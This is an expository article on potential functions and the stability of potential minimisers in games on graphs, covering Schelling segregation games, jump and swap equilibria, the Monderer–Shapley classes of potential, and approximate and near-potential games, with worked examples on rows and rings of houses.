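# Potential functions and the stability of potential minimisers in games played on graphs

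## Agents on a graph, the moves they can make, and what counts as stable

A game on a graph is a mathematical model of agents who each hold a place in a network and care about who or what is next to them. The agents may be households choosing homes, or people deciding whether to take up a new technology that their friends may use. Economists and computer scientists study such games largely to learn whether there is an arrangement that no agent wants to leave, and whether agents who look only after themselves will reach it. A potential function is one of the main tools for answering these questions. It assigns a single number to every arrangement, and the number falls each time an agent makes a move that benefits it.

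### The graph and the costs

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and lines, called edges, that each join two nodes. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours. For example, the nodes could be five houses in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with an edge between each house and the next. Houses 1 and 5 have degree one, and the other three have degree two. Four agents live in the row, two red and two blue. An agent's colour is its type, which never changes. An arrangement is a full list of which agent is at which node. In the starting arrangement, houses 1 to 4 hold red, blue, red and blue agents, in that order, and house 5 is empty.

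Each agent tries to minimise its cost, which here is the share of its neighbours who belong to the other type. An agent with no neighbours has cost 1, the highest possible. In the starting row, all four agents have cost 1 because all their neighbours are of the other type. Many papers instead use utility, which agents try to maximise. The matching utility is the share of an agent's neighbours who belong to its own type, or zero if it has no neighbours. Cost and utility always add up to 1, so agents behave the same way under either definition.

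Total cost, or social cost, is the sum of the agents' costs, and total utility, or social welfare, is the sum of their utilities. An unlike edge is an edge whose two ends hold agents of different types, so an edge that leads to an empty house does not count. The starting row has a total cost of 4, a total utility of 0 and three unlike edges.

How evenly a graph spreads its edges matters a good deal. Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games*, measure this by subtracting the smallest degree from the largest. A graph is regular if the difference is zero and almost regular if it is one. A ring is regular and a row is almost regular. A rectangular grid in which each cell touches the cells above, below, left and right is neither, because inner cells have degree four and corner cells have degree two. Joining the grid's opposite borders makes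 it regular.

Each agent's cost is the share of its neighbours that are unlike it, so a move can lower an agent's cost while increasing its number of unlike neighbours. For example, an agent might leave a node where its only neighbour is unlike it for a node where two of its four neighbours are. Its cost falls from 1 to ½, but its number of unlike neighbours rises from one to two. This cannot happen on a regular graph with an agent at every node, because all the shares have the same denominator. Total cost on such a graph is twice the number of edges between unlike agents, divided by the common degree.

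Bilò and colleagues count what they call monochromatic edges, whose two ends hold agents of the same type. When no node is empty, every other edge joins agents of different types, so when one count rises, the other falls by the same amount.

### Schelling's segregation model

The best-known game of this kind began as a pencil-and-paper exercise by the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1969) lined up 35 plusses and 35 zeros in an order taken from a column of random digits. A symbol was content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, were like itself. At the start, 24 of the 70 were discontented. Schelling took these in turn from the left. He skipped any that earlier moves had made content and inserted each of the others between two symbols at the nearest point where half its neighbours would match. This first pass left eight previously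 content symbols discontented, but after a second pass every symbol was content. The line then consisted of six solid blocks of about twelve symbols each, and thirty symbols had no unlike neighbour within four places. Strictly alternating plusses and zeros would also have made every symbol content.

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, repeated the exercise on a board of 13 by 16 squares, with 138 agents and the remaining squares vacant. An agent's neighbours were now the agents on the surrounding squares, of which there are eight in the middle of the board, five along a side and three in a corner. A discontented agent moved to the nearest vacant square that met its demand. When agents demanded that half their neighbours be of their own type, the average share of like neighbours rose from 53 per cent for one type and 46 per cent for the other to about five-sixths and four-fifths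 in one of the final boards. When they demanded only about a third, segregation was slight. The demanded fraction is the tolerance threshold, which later authors write as τ.

Two remarks in the 1971 paper bear on everything that follows. One concerns bookkeeping. Separation, Schelling wrote, "is a reciprocal thing": for every white with a black neighbour there is exactly one black with a white neighbour. If one goes round all the agents and adds up their unlike neighbours, each unlike edge therefore enters the sum twice, once from either end. (In the row of houses the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, for three unlike edges.)

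Schelling also gave a reason to expect the line to settle. When an agent moves, similar agents at its destination become more likely to stay and different ones more likely to leave. This argument is plausible but falls well short of a proof. Schelling warned that on the board some agents might find no vacant square that suits them. Agents in the model also don't look ahead. On its turn, each agent considers only the neighbours it would have at that moment.

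### Strategic agents

For decades, most work on Schelling's model used simulations or probability theory to study random movers. Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018), in *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, turned the model into a game in which agents choose where to go. In Schelling's text, a discontented agent moves to the nearest satisfactory spot. The 2018 paper describes his agents as moving to random places, which better fits many of the later simulations. In both versions a discontented agent follows a fixed rule, whereas a strategic agent moves only if doing so strictly lowers its own cost.

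Chauhan and colleagues keep the threshold τ in their cost function. If *s* is the share of an agent's neighbours who are like it, the agent's cost is max(0, τ − *s*), and an isolated agent's cost is τ. With τ at one half, an agent with a quarter of its neighbours like itself has a cost of ¼. It will move to a place where the share is three-eighths, even though that is still below the threshold, whereas on Schelling's board it would move only to a place that met the threshold. An agent at or above the threshold has zero cost and no reason to seek a more uniform neighbourhood. In part of the paper, agents also have favourite nodes and use the distance to the favourite to choose between places with equal cost.

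*Schelling Games on Graphs* (Elkind, Gan and colleagues, 2019) simplifies the cost function by dropping the threshold, so an agent gains from any move that gives it a larger share of similar neighbours. This is the same as setting τ to 1, as in the row of houses. The paper also allows stubborn agents, who never move. *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* (Echzell, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019) keeps the threshold and allows more than two types. In one version, an agent treats all other types as a single group; in another, it compares its own type only with the largest other group nearby.

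The main part of what Chauhan and colleagues call "social cost" is the number of agents who fall short of the threshold. Echzell and colleagues call the same count "placement cost". Neither is the sum of the agents' costs, so an agent that narrowly misses its demand counts as much as one that misses it by a long way. A sum would give the second agent much more weight.

According to Echzell and colleagues, earlier studies, including Schelling's, assumed that agents who keep improving their positions eventually stop moving. The new model requires each move to lower a precisely defined cost, so one can try to prove this assumption or find a counterexample.

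### Changing an action, jumping and swapping

An improving move makes the agent who takes it strictly better off. The available moves differ from game to game.

In some games, each agent stays at its node and picks an action, such as one of two technologies, and its cost depends on the actions its neighbours pick. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) considers three types of agent. A conformist wants to match as many neighbours as possible, so its cost can be the number of neighbours who act differently. A rebel wants to match as few as possible, so its cost can be the number who act as it does. A stubborn agent never changes its action. These costs are counts of neighbours, whereas the segregation games use shares.

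In a jump, one agent leaves its node for an empty one. In the row of houses, the agents settle after three jumps. The blue agent in house 2 jumps to house 5, next to the other blue agent. That leaves the red agent in house 1 with no neighbour, so it jumps to house 2, beside the other red agent. The red agent in house 3, which still has a blue neighbour, then jumps to house 1.

| Houses 1 to 5 | Agents' costs, left to right | Total cost | Unlike edges |
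|---|---|---|---|
| red, blue, red, blue, empty | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| red, empty, red, blue, blue | 1, 1, ½, 0 | 2½ | 1 |
| empty, red, red, blue, blue | 0, ½, ½, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| red, red, empty, blue, blue | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second jump cut the mover's cost from 1 to 0 but left the number of unlike edges unchanged. So the plain count of unlike edges is not a potential function for this game, because an improving move does not always lower it.

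In a swap, two agents trade nodes. Swaps are the natural move when no node is empty, and Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues (2019), in *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs*, studied them for agents without a threshold. Both agents must strictly gain, so they must be of different types. If two red agents trade places, the pattern of colours stays the same and each takes on the other's cost, so one can gain only if the other loses. Bilò and colleagues also study local swaps, in which only neighbours may trade. An arrangement with no improving swap also has no improving local swap, but the converse does not always hold.

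An arrangement is stable, or an equilibrium, if it has no improving move of the permitted kind. Stability under jumps and stability under swaps are still the standard notions in this literature, and *Stability in Distance Preservation Games on Graphs* (2026) uses both for a newer family of games.

### Pure equilibrium, and the gap that Nash's theorem leaves

When agents change actions or jump, the stable arrangements are the pure Nash equilibria. In a pure Nash equilibrium, no agent can strictly lower its cost by changing its own action or node while the others keep theirs. "Pure" means that each agent chooses one definite action or node rather than choosing at random.

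Swap stability differs from Nash equilibrium because a swap involves two agents. When every node is occupied, no agent can move alone, so every arrangement would be a Nash equilibrium under the literal definition. Chauhan and colleagues therefore describe swap-stable arrangements as "2-coalitional" equilibria, stable against pairs of agents who act together. Because both agents must agree to a swap, an arrangement can be swap-stable even when a swap would lower the total cost. Suppose red, blue and red agents occupy a row of three houses, so that each has a cost of 1. Either red agent could lower its cost to ½ by swapping with the blue agent, because one of its two neighbours would then be red. The blue agent would move to the end of the row, next to a red agent, and its cost would still be 1, so it refuses. The row is therefore swap-stable with a total cost of 3, although the order blue,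 red, red has a total cost of 1½.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, in which a player assigns probabilities to its options and lets chance decide. The proof matches each combination of mixed strategies, one for each player, with all the combinations in which every player does as well as possible against what the others were doing in the original. The set of these best replies is convex, meaning that any blend of two of them is also a best reply. The matching also has a closed graph, so the best replies vary without sudden gaps as the original combination changes. A fixed-point theorem due to Kakutani then yields a combination that is among its own best replies, and that combination is an equilibrium. This argument does not work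 if players may use only pure strategies, because a player choosing between house 1 and house 5 cannot choose a blend of the two.

A game between two agents joined by one edge can have a mixed equilibrium but no pure one. Suppose one agent is a conformist, the other is a rebel, and each has two actions to choose from. The rebel wants to change when their actions match, and the conformist wants to change when they differ, so none of the four arrangements is stable. This game is matching pennies, and *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the basic example of how a game with both conformists and rebels can lack a pure equilibrium. It still has a mixed equilibrium, as Nash's theorem guarantees. If both agents toss a fair coin, each has an expected cost of ½ whatever it does, so neither can do better by changing.

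Equilibria in which players randomise are unsuitable for most of the uses people have in mind. Vanelli and colleagues consider only pure equilibria because these correspond to definite states of the network, such as who has adopted which technology. Randomising causes a further problem when players choose homes. Nash assumes a payoff for every combination of strategies, but two households cannot occupy the same node, and households that drew their nodes independently could end up at the same one. Nash's theorem also does not cover swaps, because it concerns players who deviate one at a time.

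Some segregation games have no pure equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues give an example with ten agents on an eleven-node tree (a connected graph without cycles), where every arrangement leaves some agent an improving jump. Agarwal and colleagues give a ten-node tree on which every arrangement leaves some pair an improving swap. For games that mix the different types of agent they study, Cao and colleagues prove that large, sparse random networks almost surely have no pure equilibrium. Anyone who wants to rely on a pure equilibrium in a particular game therefore has to prove that it exists, usually by finding a potential function.

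## Why an arrangement with the smallest potential is stable

Most proofs that a pure equilibrium exists use one short lemma. Suppose a game has finitely many arrangements, and a function Φ assigns a number to each of them such that every improving move strictly decreases Φ. Then every arrangement that minimises Φ is an equilibrium.

There are finitely many arrangements, so Φ reaches its minimum at some arrangement *a*. If an agent had an improving move from *a* to *b*, then Φ(*b*) would be smaller than Φ(*a*). That is impossible because Φ(*a*) is the minimum, so no agent has an improving move at *a*.

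This argument does not depend on the graph, the costs or the kind of move, so it covers changes of action, jumps and swaps. It needs the set of arrangements to be finite only to guarantee that a minimum exists, since a function with the values 1, ½, ¼ and so on has none. It also works for a local minimum, because if no single move lowers Φ, no single move is improving.

Φ must strictly decrease with every improving move, because a function that merely never rises on such moves can have an unstable minimiser. For example, a row of six houses that hold red, empty, red, empty, blue, blue has no unlike edges, which is the minimum possible. Yet the red agent in house 1 has no neighbour and a cost of 1, and by jumping to house 2 it would get a red neighbour and a cost of 0. The number of unlike edges would stay at zero.

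### Four kinds of potential

In *Potential Games*, Monderer and Shapley (1996) distinguished potentials by how closely they follow the mover's own cost. The differences are easiest to see when Φ is fixed and the costs vary. In this example, conformists stay at their nodes and choose between two actions, and Φ is the number of edges joining agents who choose different actions. When agent *i* switches, only the edges at its node can contribute to the change in Φ. This change is denoted ΔΦ, and the change in the agent's cost is denoted Δcᵢ.

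| Kind of potential | Condition on every change by any agent *i* | A cost for which Φ meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ΔΦ = Δcᵢ | The number of neighbours who act differently |
| Weighted | ΔΦ = wᵢΔcᵢ, with a fixed positive weight wᵢ for each agent | The share of neighbours who act differently (wᵢ is the agent's degree) |
| Ordinal | ΔΦ is negative exactly when Δcᵢ is negative | The cube of the number of neighbours who act differently |
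| Generalised ordinal | ΔΦ is negative whenever Δcᵢ is negative | 1 if every neighbour acts differently, otherwise 0 |

With cubed costs, no fixed weight relates the change in an agent's cost to the change in Φ. An agent with three neighbours who goes from three disagreements to none cuts its cost by 27 and Φ by 3, a ratio of nine. If it goes from two disagreements to one, it cuts its cost by 7 and Φ by 1, a ratio of seven.

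Each condition in the table implies the one below it. The lemma assumes only the last and weakest, so a minimiser is stable under all four. The stronger conditions lead to further results.

With an ordinal potential, an arrangement is an equilibrium exactly when no single change lowers Φ, because any change that lowered Φ would also benefit the agent making it. Betancourt (2025), in *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, notes this for exact potentials in games where agents choose their own links. With a generalised ordinal potential, every local minimiser of Φ is still an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be a local minimiser. In the last row of the table, for example, an agent with three neighbours, two of whom act differently from it, already has zero cost and no reason to switch, even though switching would lower Φ by one.

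Exact and weighted potentials also limit how much an agent can gain by deviating alone. If Φ at some arrangement is within ε of its minimum, no agent there can gain more than ε when the potential is exact, and agent i can gain no more than ε/wᵢ when it is weighted. An ordinal potential gives no such bound, because any change to its values that preserves their order yields another ordinal potential for the same game. Two exact potentials for the same game, by contrast, can differ only by a constant. The best-known games with exact potentials are Rosenthal's congestion games, in which the cost of a shared resource depends on how many agents use it.

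The weighted case shows why segregation games are harder than games played from fixed positions. A conformist's weight is its degree, which stays the same because the agent never leaves its node. A household may move from a node of degree one to a node of degree four, so it has no single weight.

### What one move can change

To prove that a function is a potential, one has to compare its values before and after an arbitrary improving move. This is manageable on a graph because the move affects only the terms that involve the mover.

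Suppose the potential function counts unlike edges, and two agents at nodes of degrees *d* and *d′* swap places. Only edges that touch at least one of these nodes can change between like and unlike. There are at most *d* + *d′* such edges, so the count changes by at most *d* + *d′*. The same bound holds for a jump, because unlike edges can disappear only at the old node and appear only at the new one. If the function instead sums agents' costs, a jump can change only the costs of the mover and its old and new neighbours, so at most *d* + *d′* + 1 terms change.

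This accounting limits the size of the change but does not determine its sign. The proof must still show that the change is negative whenever the mover gains. That step fails when a household's move lowers the share of its neighbours who are unlike it but raises the number of them.

Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, carry out both steps for agents who pick a location and care about the mix of types there. Their function has one term per location, so when an agent moves, only the terms for the location it left and the one it joined change. If an agent's cost is the number of agents at its location divided by the number of its own type there, the function changes by exactly the change in the logarithm of the mover's cost. The function therefore falls whenever a move lowers the mover's cost.

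### A ring of six and a ring of eight

On a fully occupied ring, we can work out the sign by hand. Suppose a red agent with cost *r* and a blue agent with cost *b* are not neighbours. If they swap, the red agent gets the blue agent's neighbours. Those who were like the blue agent are unlike the red one, so the red agent's new cost is 1 − *b*. Likewise, the blue agent's new cost is 1 − *r*. Both gain exactly when *r* + *b* is greater than 1.

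Every node has two edges, so the two nodes have 2(*r* + *b*) unlike edges before the swap and 2(2 − *r* − *b*) after it. The count changes by 4(1 − *r* − *b*), which is negative exactly when both agents gain. If the two agents are neighbours, the edge between them stays unlike after the swap, and they gain only if *r* + *b* exceeds 1½. The count falls in that case too. These conditions are special cases, for the ring, of a test that Bilò and colleagues prove for two types on any fully occupied graph.

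Suppose the nodes of a six-node ring hold R B R B R B in order. Every agent has cost 1 and all six edges are unlike. If the agents at nodes 1 and 4 swap, the ring becomes B B R R R B, where node 6 is next to node 1. Each agent that moved now has a share of like neighbours of 1, up from 0. The number of unlike edges falls from six to two, which is the largest drop one swap can produce here, since both nodes have degree two. Two is also the smallest count possible, because a ring that contains both colours must change colour at least once and then change back. By the lemma, the new arrangement is an equilibrium.

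In this ring every equilibrium has two unlike edges. An arrangement with four unlike edges has two red blocks and two blue blocks. Since there are three agents of each colour, one red block and one blue block each contain a single agent. Those two agents are neighbours, each with cost 1, and they would gain by swapping.

Agents on a ring of eight can get stuck in the arrangement B B R R B B R R. Every agent has one like neighbour and one unlike neighbour, so every cost is ½. Two unlike agents who are not neighbours have costs that add up to 1, so neither gains from a swap. Two unlike neighbours who swapped would each end up with no like neighbour. The arrangement is therefore stable, even though it has four unlike edges and B B B B R R R R has only two.

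Two swaps would lead from the worse arrangement to the better one. First, the red agent at node 3 trades places with the blue agent at node 5, which gives B B B R R B R R. Neither agent's cost changes, and the count stays at four. Then the red agent at node 4 and the blue agent at node 6 both gain by trading places, and the count drops to two. Agents who move only for a strict gain never make the first swap. Some equilibria are therefore not global minimisers of the potential, although every minimiser is an equilibrium.

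### From finite improvement to a potential

A potential shows that an equilibrium exists and that improving moves eventually reach one. Each improving move lowers Φ, so a sequence of improving moves can never return to an earlier arrangement. There are finitely many arrangements, so every such sequence must end, which is the finite improvement property. It can end only at an arrangement with no improving move, which is an equilibrium.

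Monderer and Shapley proved that the converse also holds: a finite game with the finite improvement property always has a generalised ordinal potential. One such potential is Φ(*a*), the length of the longest sequence of improving moves that starts at *a*. This length is finite because the finite improvement property rules out repeated arrangements, so a sequence cannot have more steps than there are arrangements. If an improving move leads from *a* to *b*, putting that move in front of the longest sequence from *b* gives a sequence from *a* that is one step longer. So Φ(*a*) is at least Φ(*b*) + 1, and the move lowers Φ.

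In the ring of six, the alternating arrangement has the value 2 because the longest sequence of improving swaps from it has two swaps. The agents at nodes 1 and 2 can swap first, which reduces the number of unlike edges from six to four, and a second swap reduces it to two, the minimum. No sequence is longer, since every improving swap removes at least two unlike edges. Swapping the agents at nodes 1 and 4 reaches the minimum in one move, but this shorter sequence does not determine the value.

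Under this potential, every equilibrium has the value zero and so is a global minimiser. On the ring of eight, B B R R B B R R and B B B B R R R R have the same value, although they have different numbers of unlike edges. Whether an equilibrium is a global minimiser therefore depends on the potential.

The equivalence is little help in finding a potential for a new game, because defining Φ as the length of the longest improving sequence requires already knowing that every sequence ends. It is mainly useful for showing that a game has no potential, which a single improvement cycle is enough to prove. The argument uses only the arrangements and the improving moves between them, so it applies to jumps and swaps as well as to changes of action.

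### The four-step test for an exact potential

Monderer and Shapley showed how to test whether a game has an exact potential without guessing Φ. Suppose two agents, *i* and *j*, each have an alternative action, and everyone else's action stays fixed. Agent *i* switches to its alternative, then *j* does the same, then *i* switches back, then *j* switches back. Each switch changes the cost of the agent who makes it. The game has an exact potential if and only if these four changes add up to zero for every choice of agents, actions and starting arrangement.

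If an exact potential Φ exists, the sum must be zero, because the four changes are also the changes in Φ, and Φ returns to its starting value. Conversely, if the sum is zero, the two routes from one corner of the square to the opposite corner have the same total. Longer detours can be divided into such squares, so all routes between two arrangements have the same total. One can then fix a starting arrangement and define Φ at any other arrangement as the total change in the movers' costs along any route to it.

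A game between two conformists joined by one edge passes the test. If they start with matching actions and each pays 1 for a mismatch, the four changes in the mover's cost are +1, −1, +1 and −1, which sum to 0. If a rebel and a conformist start with matching actions and the rebel moves first, each move lowers the mover's cost by 1, so the changes sum to −4 and the game fails the test. This sequence is also an improvement cycle, so the game has no potential of any kind.

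A game that fails the test can still have one of the weaker potentials. Suppose each conformist's cost is the share of its neighbours who disagree with it, agent *i* has *j* as its only neighbour, and *j* has one other neighbour. If *i* and *j* start with matching actions and *i* switches first, each of *i*'s two switches adds 1 to the sum. Each of *j*'s two switches subtracts ½ because of *i*, and the effects of *j*'s other neighbour cancel. The sum is 1, so the game has no exact potential, but the number of disagreeing edges is a weighted potential.

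Betancourt gives a version of the test for network formation. Two possible links change one after the other, and each is created if it is absent or cut if it is present. The test adds up the change in utility that each step brings to the agent who controls that link. The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every pair of links, this total is the same whichever link changes first.

The test does not apply directly to segregation games, because it assumes that two agents can change their actions independently, and two households cannot live in the same house. If *i* jumps into the only empty house, *j* may take the house that *i* left, and *i* then cannot go back. To establish or rule out an exact potential for jumps, one has to add up the movers' changes along longer closed sequences. Each swap has two movers whose gains may differ, so the condition to prove for swaps is the generalised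 ordinal one, that Φ falls whenever both agents gain.

### Using total cost as the potential

Total cost, *C*, is a natural candidate for Φ, and the lemma can be adapted to it even when *C* is not a potential. When agent *i* moves from arrangement *a* to arrangement *b*, the change in total cost has two parts:

C(*b*) − C(*a*) = [cᵢ(*b*) − cᵢ(*a*)] + [the change in everyone else's cost].

Suppose that no move can raise the others' costs by more than *K* in total. If *a* minimises the total cost *C*, no move from *a* can lower *C*, so the mover's gain is at most the harm to the others, which is at most *K*. If every improving move in the game gains the mover more than *K*, no agent has an improving move from *a*, and *a* is fully stable. Under that condition, every improving move also lowers *C*, because the mover's gain exceeds any harm to the others, so *C* is a generalised ordinal potential.

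*K* needs to cover only improving moves, which can make it much smaller. When each conformist's cost is the number of neighbours who act differently, each disagreeing edge adds 1 to the cost of both its ends. An improving move therefore lowers the neighbours' total cost by as much as it lowers the mover's own. Since such moves do no net harm, *K* can be zero.

For costs that are shares, a crude estimate of *K* is useless. A mover's arrival or departure can raise the cost of an agent with *m* neighbours, counting the mover, by at most 1/*m*. On a nearly full regular graph of degree *d*, a jump affects up to *d* old neighbours and *d* new ones, each by at most about 1/*d*, so the estimate of *K* is about 2. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so no agent could gain that much. This is why proofs for segregation games use a close analysis of which neighbours an improving move can hurt.

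Some improving moves raise the total cost. Suppose four red and four blue agents live on two separate pieces of a graph. The small piece is a row of three houses, with red agents in the first two and the third empty. In the other piece, a red agent at the end of a row lives next to a second red agent, who lives next to a blue agent. The other three blue agents each have that blue agent as their only neighbour. The red agent beside the blue one has cost ½, that blue agent has cost ¼, and everyone else has cost 0, so the total is ¾. No arrangement has a lower total. If every agent has a neighbour of its own type, the arrangement has the same pattern as this one, up to an exchange of colours or a shift of the pair in the small piece. Any other arrangement contains an agent with cost 1.

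The red agent with cost ½ can still lower its cost to 0 by jumping to the empty house, which is next to a red agent, so the arrangement with the lowest total cost is not an equilibrium. When it jumps, the cost of the blue agent it leaves falls by ¼, but the red agent at the end of the row loses its only neighbour and its cost rises from 0 to 1. The other agents' costs rise by ¾ in total, more than the ½ the jumping agent gains, so total cost rises to 1.

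The bound is exact in the two-agent game between a rebel and a conformist. One agent always has cost 1 and the other has cost 0, so the total cost is 1 in all four arrangements and every arrangement minimises it. A move can harm the other agent by at most 1, and in each arrangement one agent can gain exactly 1 by moving.

### Approximate equilibria and near-potential games

An arrangement in which no agent can lower its cost by more than ε is an ε-equilibrium. It is a reasonable prediction if agents ignore small gains or if moving costs them something. An arrangement that minimises total cost is a *K*-equilibrium.

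Guo, Li and Zhang (2024), in *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games*, use a general form of the same idea. A function Φ is an α-potential if, for every change by a single agent, the change in Φ differs from the change in that agent's cost by at most α. If Φ at some arrangement is within ε of its lowest possible value, the arrangement is an (α + ε)-equilibrium. The proof is the same as for total cost. An agent who gained more than α + ε by moving would lower Φ by more than ε, taking it below its lowest possible value. If *K* bounds the harm from every move and its reverse, total cost is an α-potential with α = *K*.

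Guo and colleagues developed the framework for games that unfold over time under random shocks, where exact potentials are rare. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) applies the same result to a narrower family of such games. The allowance for ε matters when agents have infinitely many strategies, because Φ may then have no minimiser.

Being an α-potential game means little unless α is small. As Guo and colleagues point out, if costs never exceed some number *M* in absolute value, the zero function is a 2*M*-potential. They find that α shrinks at least as fast as 1/*N* in certain games with *N* agents, where each agent responds only to averages over the population. A sparse graph does not make α small in this way, because an agent with four neighbours can strongly affect each of them however large the graph is.

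Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, study agents who each choose a level of activity, such as effort, and respond to a weighted sum of their neighbours' levels. When utilities are quadratic, α is proportional to how much the weights that pairs of agents give each other differ. Schelling's remark that separation is reciprocal describes the ideal case, in which both ends of an edge give it the same weight. In one of the paper's examples, four friends value one another almost equally, and α is 0.33, while the largest utility any of them can obtain is 3.30.

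Rokade and colleagues also show how agents can reach an approximate equilibrium without anyone minimising Φ. If each agent moves only when it can gain more than α + ε, every move lowers Φ by more than ε, because the decrease in Φ differs from the mover's gain by at most α. Since Φ is bounded, the moves must stop at an (α + ε)-equilibrium.

The guarantee is much weaker if agents take every gain, however small. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference between an agent's gains from the same move in each game. Adding 1 to everyone's cost in every arrangement gives a game at distance zero from the original, because no agent's incentives change. Finding the closest exact potential game is a convex optimisation problem, for which efficient methods exist, but finding the closest weighted or ordinal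 potential game is not a convex problem.

If agents take turns at random and make any improving move, and the game lies within δ of an exact potential game and has *h* arrangements, play eventually stays among δ*h*-equilibria. Suppose play keeps returning to the same arrangements. The gains around a closed sequence of moves add up to zero in the potential game, and each gain differs by at most δ between the two games. The gains around a closed sequence of at most *h* moves therefore total at most δ*h* in the original game. Each gain is positive because agents only make improving moves, so no single gain exceeds δ*h*.

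The factor *h* can be very large. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million arrangements, so if δ is one thousandth, the theorem's bound on gains is about a thousand. But a minimiser of the nearby game's potential is a δ-equilibrium however many arrangements there are.

An example from the same paper shows that play can still cycle in a game close to one with the finite improvement property. Two agents each choose A or B, and both start at A. The first gains 1 by switching to B, and the second then gains 2 by doing the same. The first would now lose a tiny amount θ by returning to A, so play stops. If one payoff changes by 2θ, the first agent instead gains θ by returning. The second then gains 1 by returning too, and the cycle starts again.

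The original game has a generalised ordinal potential because every sequence of improving moves ends, but an arbitrarily small change destroys it. The game is not close to an exact potential game. The movers' gains around the four arrangements add up to 4 − θ, and they would have to add up to zero in an exact potential game, so at least one of the four gains would have to change by about 1. A generalised ordinal potential can therefore guarantee stability in the game as written without guaranteeing it when the costs contain small errors.

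In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) explain what separates a game from the exact potential games. They draw a graph whose nodes are whole arrangements and whose edges join arrangements that differ in one agent's action. The flow along each edge is the gain of the agent who changes action. Any finite game splits into three parts. In the potential part, the flow along each edge is the difference in a single function's value between the two arrangements. In the harmonic part, the flow circulates, so the gains around some closed routes do not sum to zero. The nonstrategic part changes what agents receive without changing their incentives.

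Exact potential games are those with no harmonic part. Matching pennies, the game between the rebel and the conformist, is harmonic. Except in special cases, harmonic games have no pure equilibrium.

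## Payoffs that add up over pairs of neighbours

If each agent's cost is a sum over its neighbours, and the two agents joined by an edge always incur the same cost from it, then half the total cost is an exact potential. Suppose agents *i* and *j* each incur a cost wᵢⱼ when they are neighbours, which is negative if they like each other's company. When *i* moves, its cost loses some of these terms and gains others. Each term also appears in the neighbour's cost, so the other agents' costs together change by the same amount as *i*'s, Δcᵢ. Total cost therefore changes by 2Δcᵢ, and half of it, which is the sum of wᵢⱼ over all edges, changes by Δcᵢ.

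### Friends and enemies nearby

Elkind and colleagues apply this accounting to a variant of Schelling's model. An agent with *f* friends and *e* enemies among its neighbours has utility αf − βe, where α and β are non-negative constants, so its cost is βe − αf. Friends can be agents of the same type or agents linked in an arbitrary social network, as long as friendship is mutual.

Suppose an agent jumps from a node where it has *f* friends and *e* enemies to one where it has *f′* and *e′*. Its cost changes by β(e′ − e) − α(f′ − f), which is negative if the jump is improving. The other agents' costs change as follows:

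- Each of the *f* friends at the old node pays α more, and each of the *e* enemies there pays β less.
- Each of the *f′* friends at the new node pays α less, and each of the *e′* enemies there pays β more.
- For an agent next to both nodes, the two changes cancel. An agent next to neither sees no change.

The others' changes add up to αf − βe − αf′ + βe′, the same as the mover's own change, so total cost falls by twice the mover's gain. This argument fails when costs are shares, because a newcomer changes the share less for a neighbour who has many other neighbours than for one who has few.

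If every agent can move, the arrangement with the smallest potential also has the smallest total cost, since the potential is half the total cost. By the lemma, this arrangement is an equilibrium. The price of stability, which is the ratio of the best equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost, is therefore 1.

This link fails when some agents are stubborn, because Elkind and colleagues measure social welfare by the utilities of the strategic agents alone, while the potential has to include the stubborn agents as if they too cared about their neighbours. Suppose three strategic agents, all friends, occupy a triangle of nodes, and each gets a utility of 1 per neighbouring friend. Another node is empty, and its only neighbours are three stubborn friends. Each strategic agent has utility 2, for a total of 6. Any of them can get 3 by jumping to the empty node, which leaves the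 other two with 1 each and cuts the total to 5. Nobody then wants to move. Every equilibrium has this form, so the price of stability is 6/5. The jump also gives each of the three stubborn agents a neighbouring friend. If we include their utilities, the total rises from 6 to 8, which is twice the mover's gain because each pair of neighbouring friends is counted once for each friend.

A stubborn neighbour's action is fixed, so its effect on a strategic agent depends only on that agent's own action. Welfare does not count the stubborn neighbour's own payoff. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) gives the general theorem that a game has an exact potential if each agent's payoff is the sum of one term that depends only on its own action and one symmetric term for every other agent. The potential counts each agent's own term and each pair's term once,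 while total cost counts own terms once and pairs' terms twice. When own terms are present, minimising the potential can therefore give too little weight to agents' effects on one another.

Agents need not be adjacent to affect each other. *Topological Distance Games* (Bullinger and Suksompong, 2022) studies agents who are affected by everyone within reach, but less by those farther away. A jump can change the payoff of every other agent. The proof still works because the distance between two agents is the same in both directions. If each pair of agents value each other equally, a stable arrangement exists however influence declines with distance.

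### Where the argument comes from

Both papers trace the idea to work on hedonic games, in which agents split into coalitions and each agent cares only about who else is in its own. Such a game is additively separable if an agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the other members, and symmetric if any two agents value each other equally. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, showed that every game with both properties has a Nash stable partition, meaning one in which no agent wants to move to another coalition or be alone. Bullinger and Suksompong point out that these games can also be seen as jump games on a graph made of separate cliques, or groups of nodes that are all neighbours. An agent joins a coalition by jumping into its clique.

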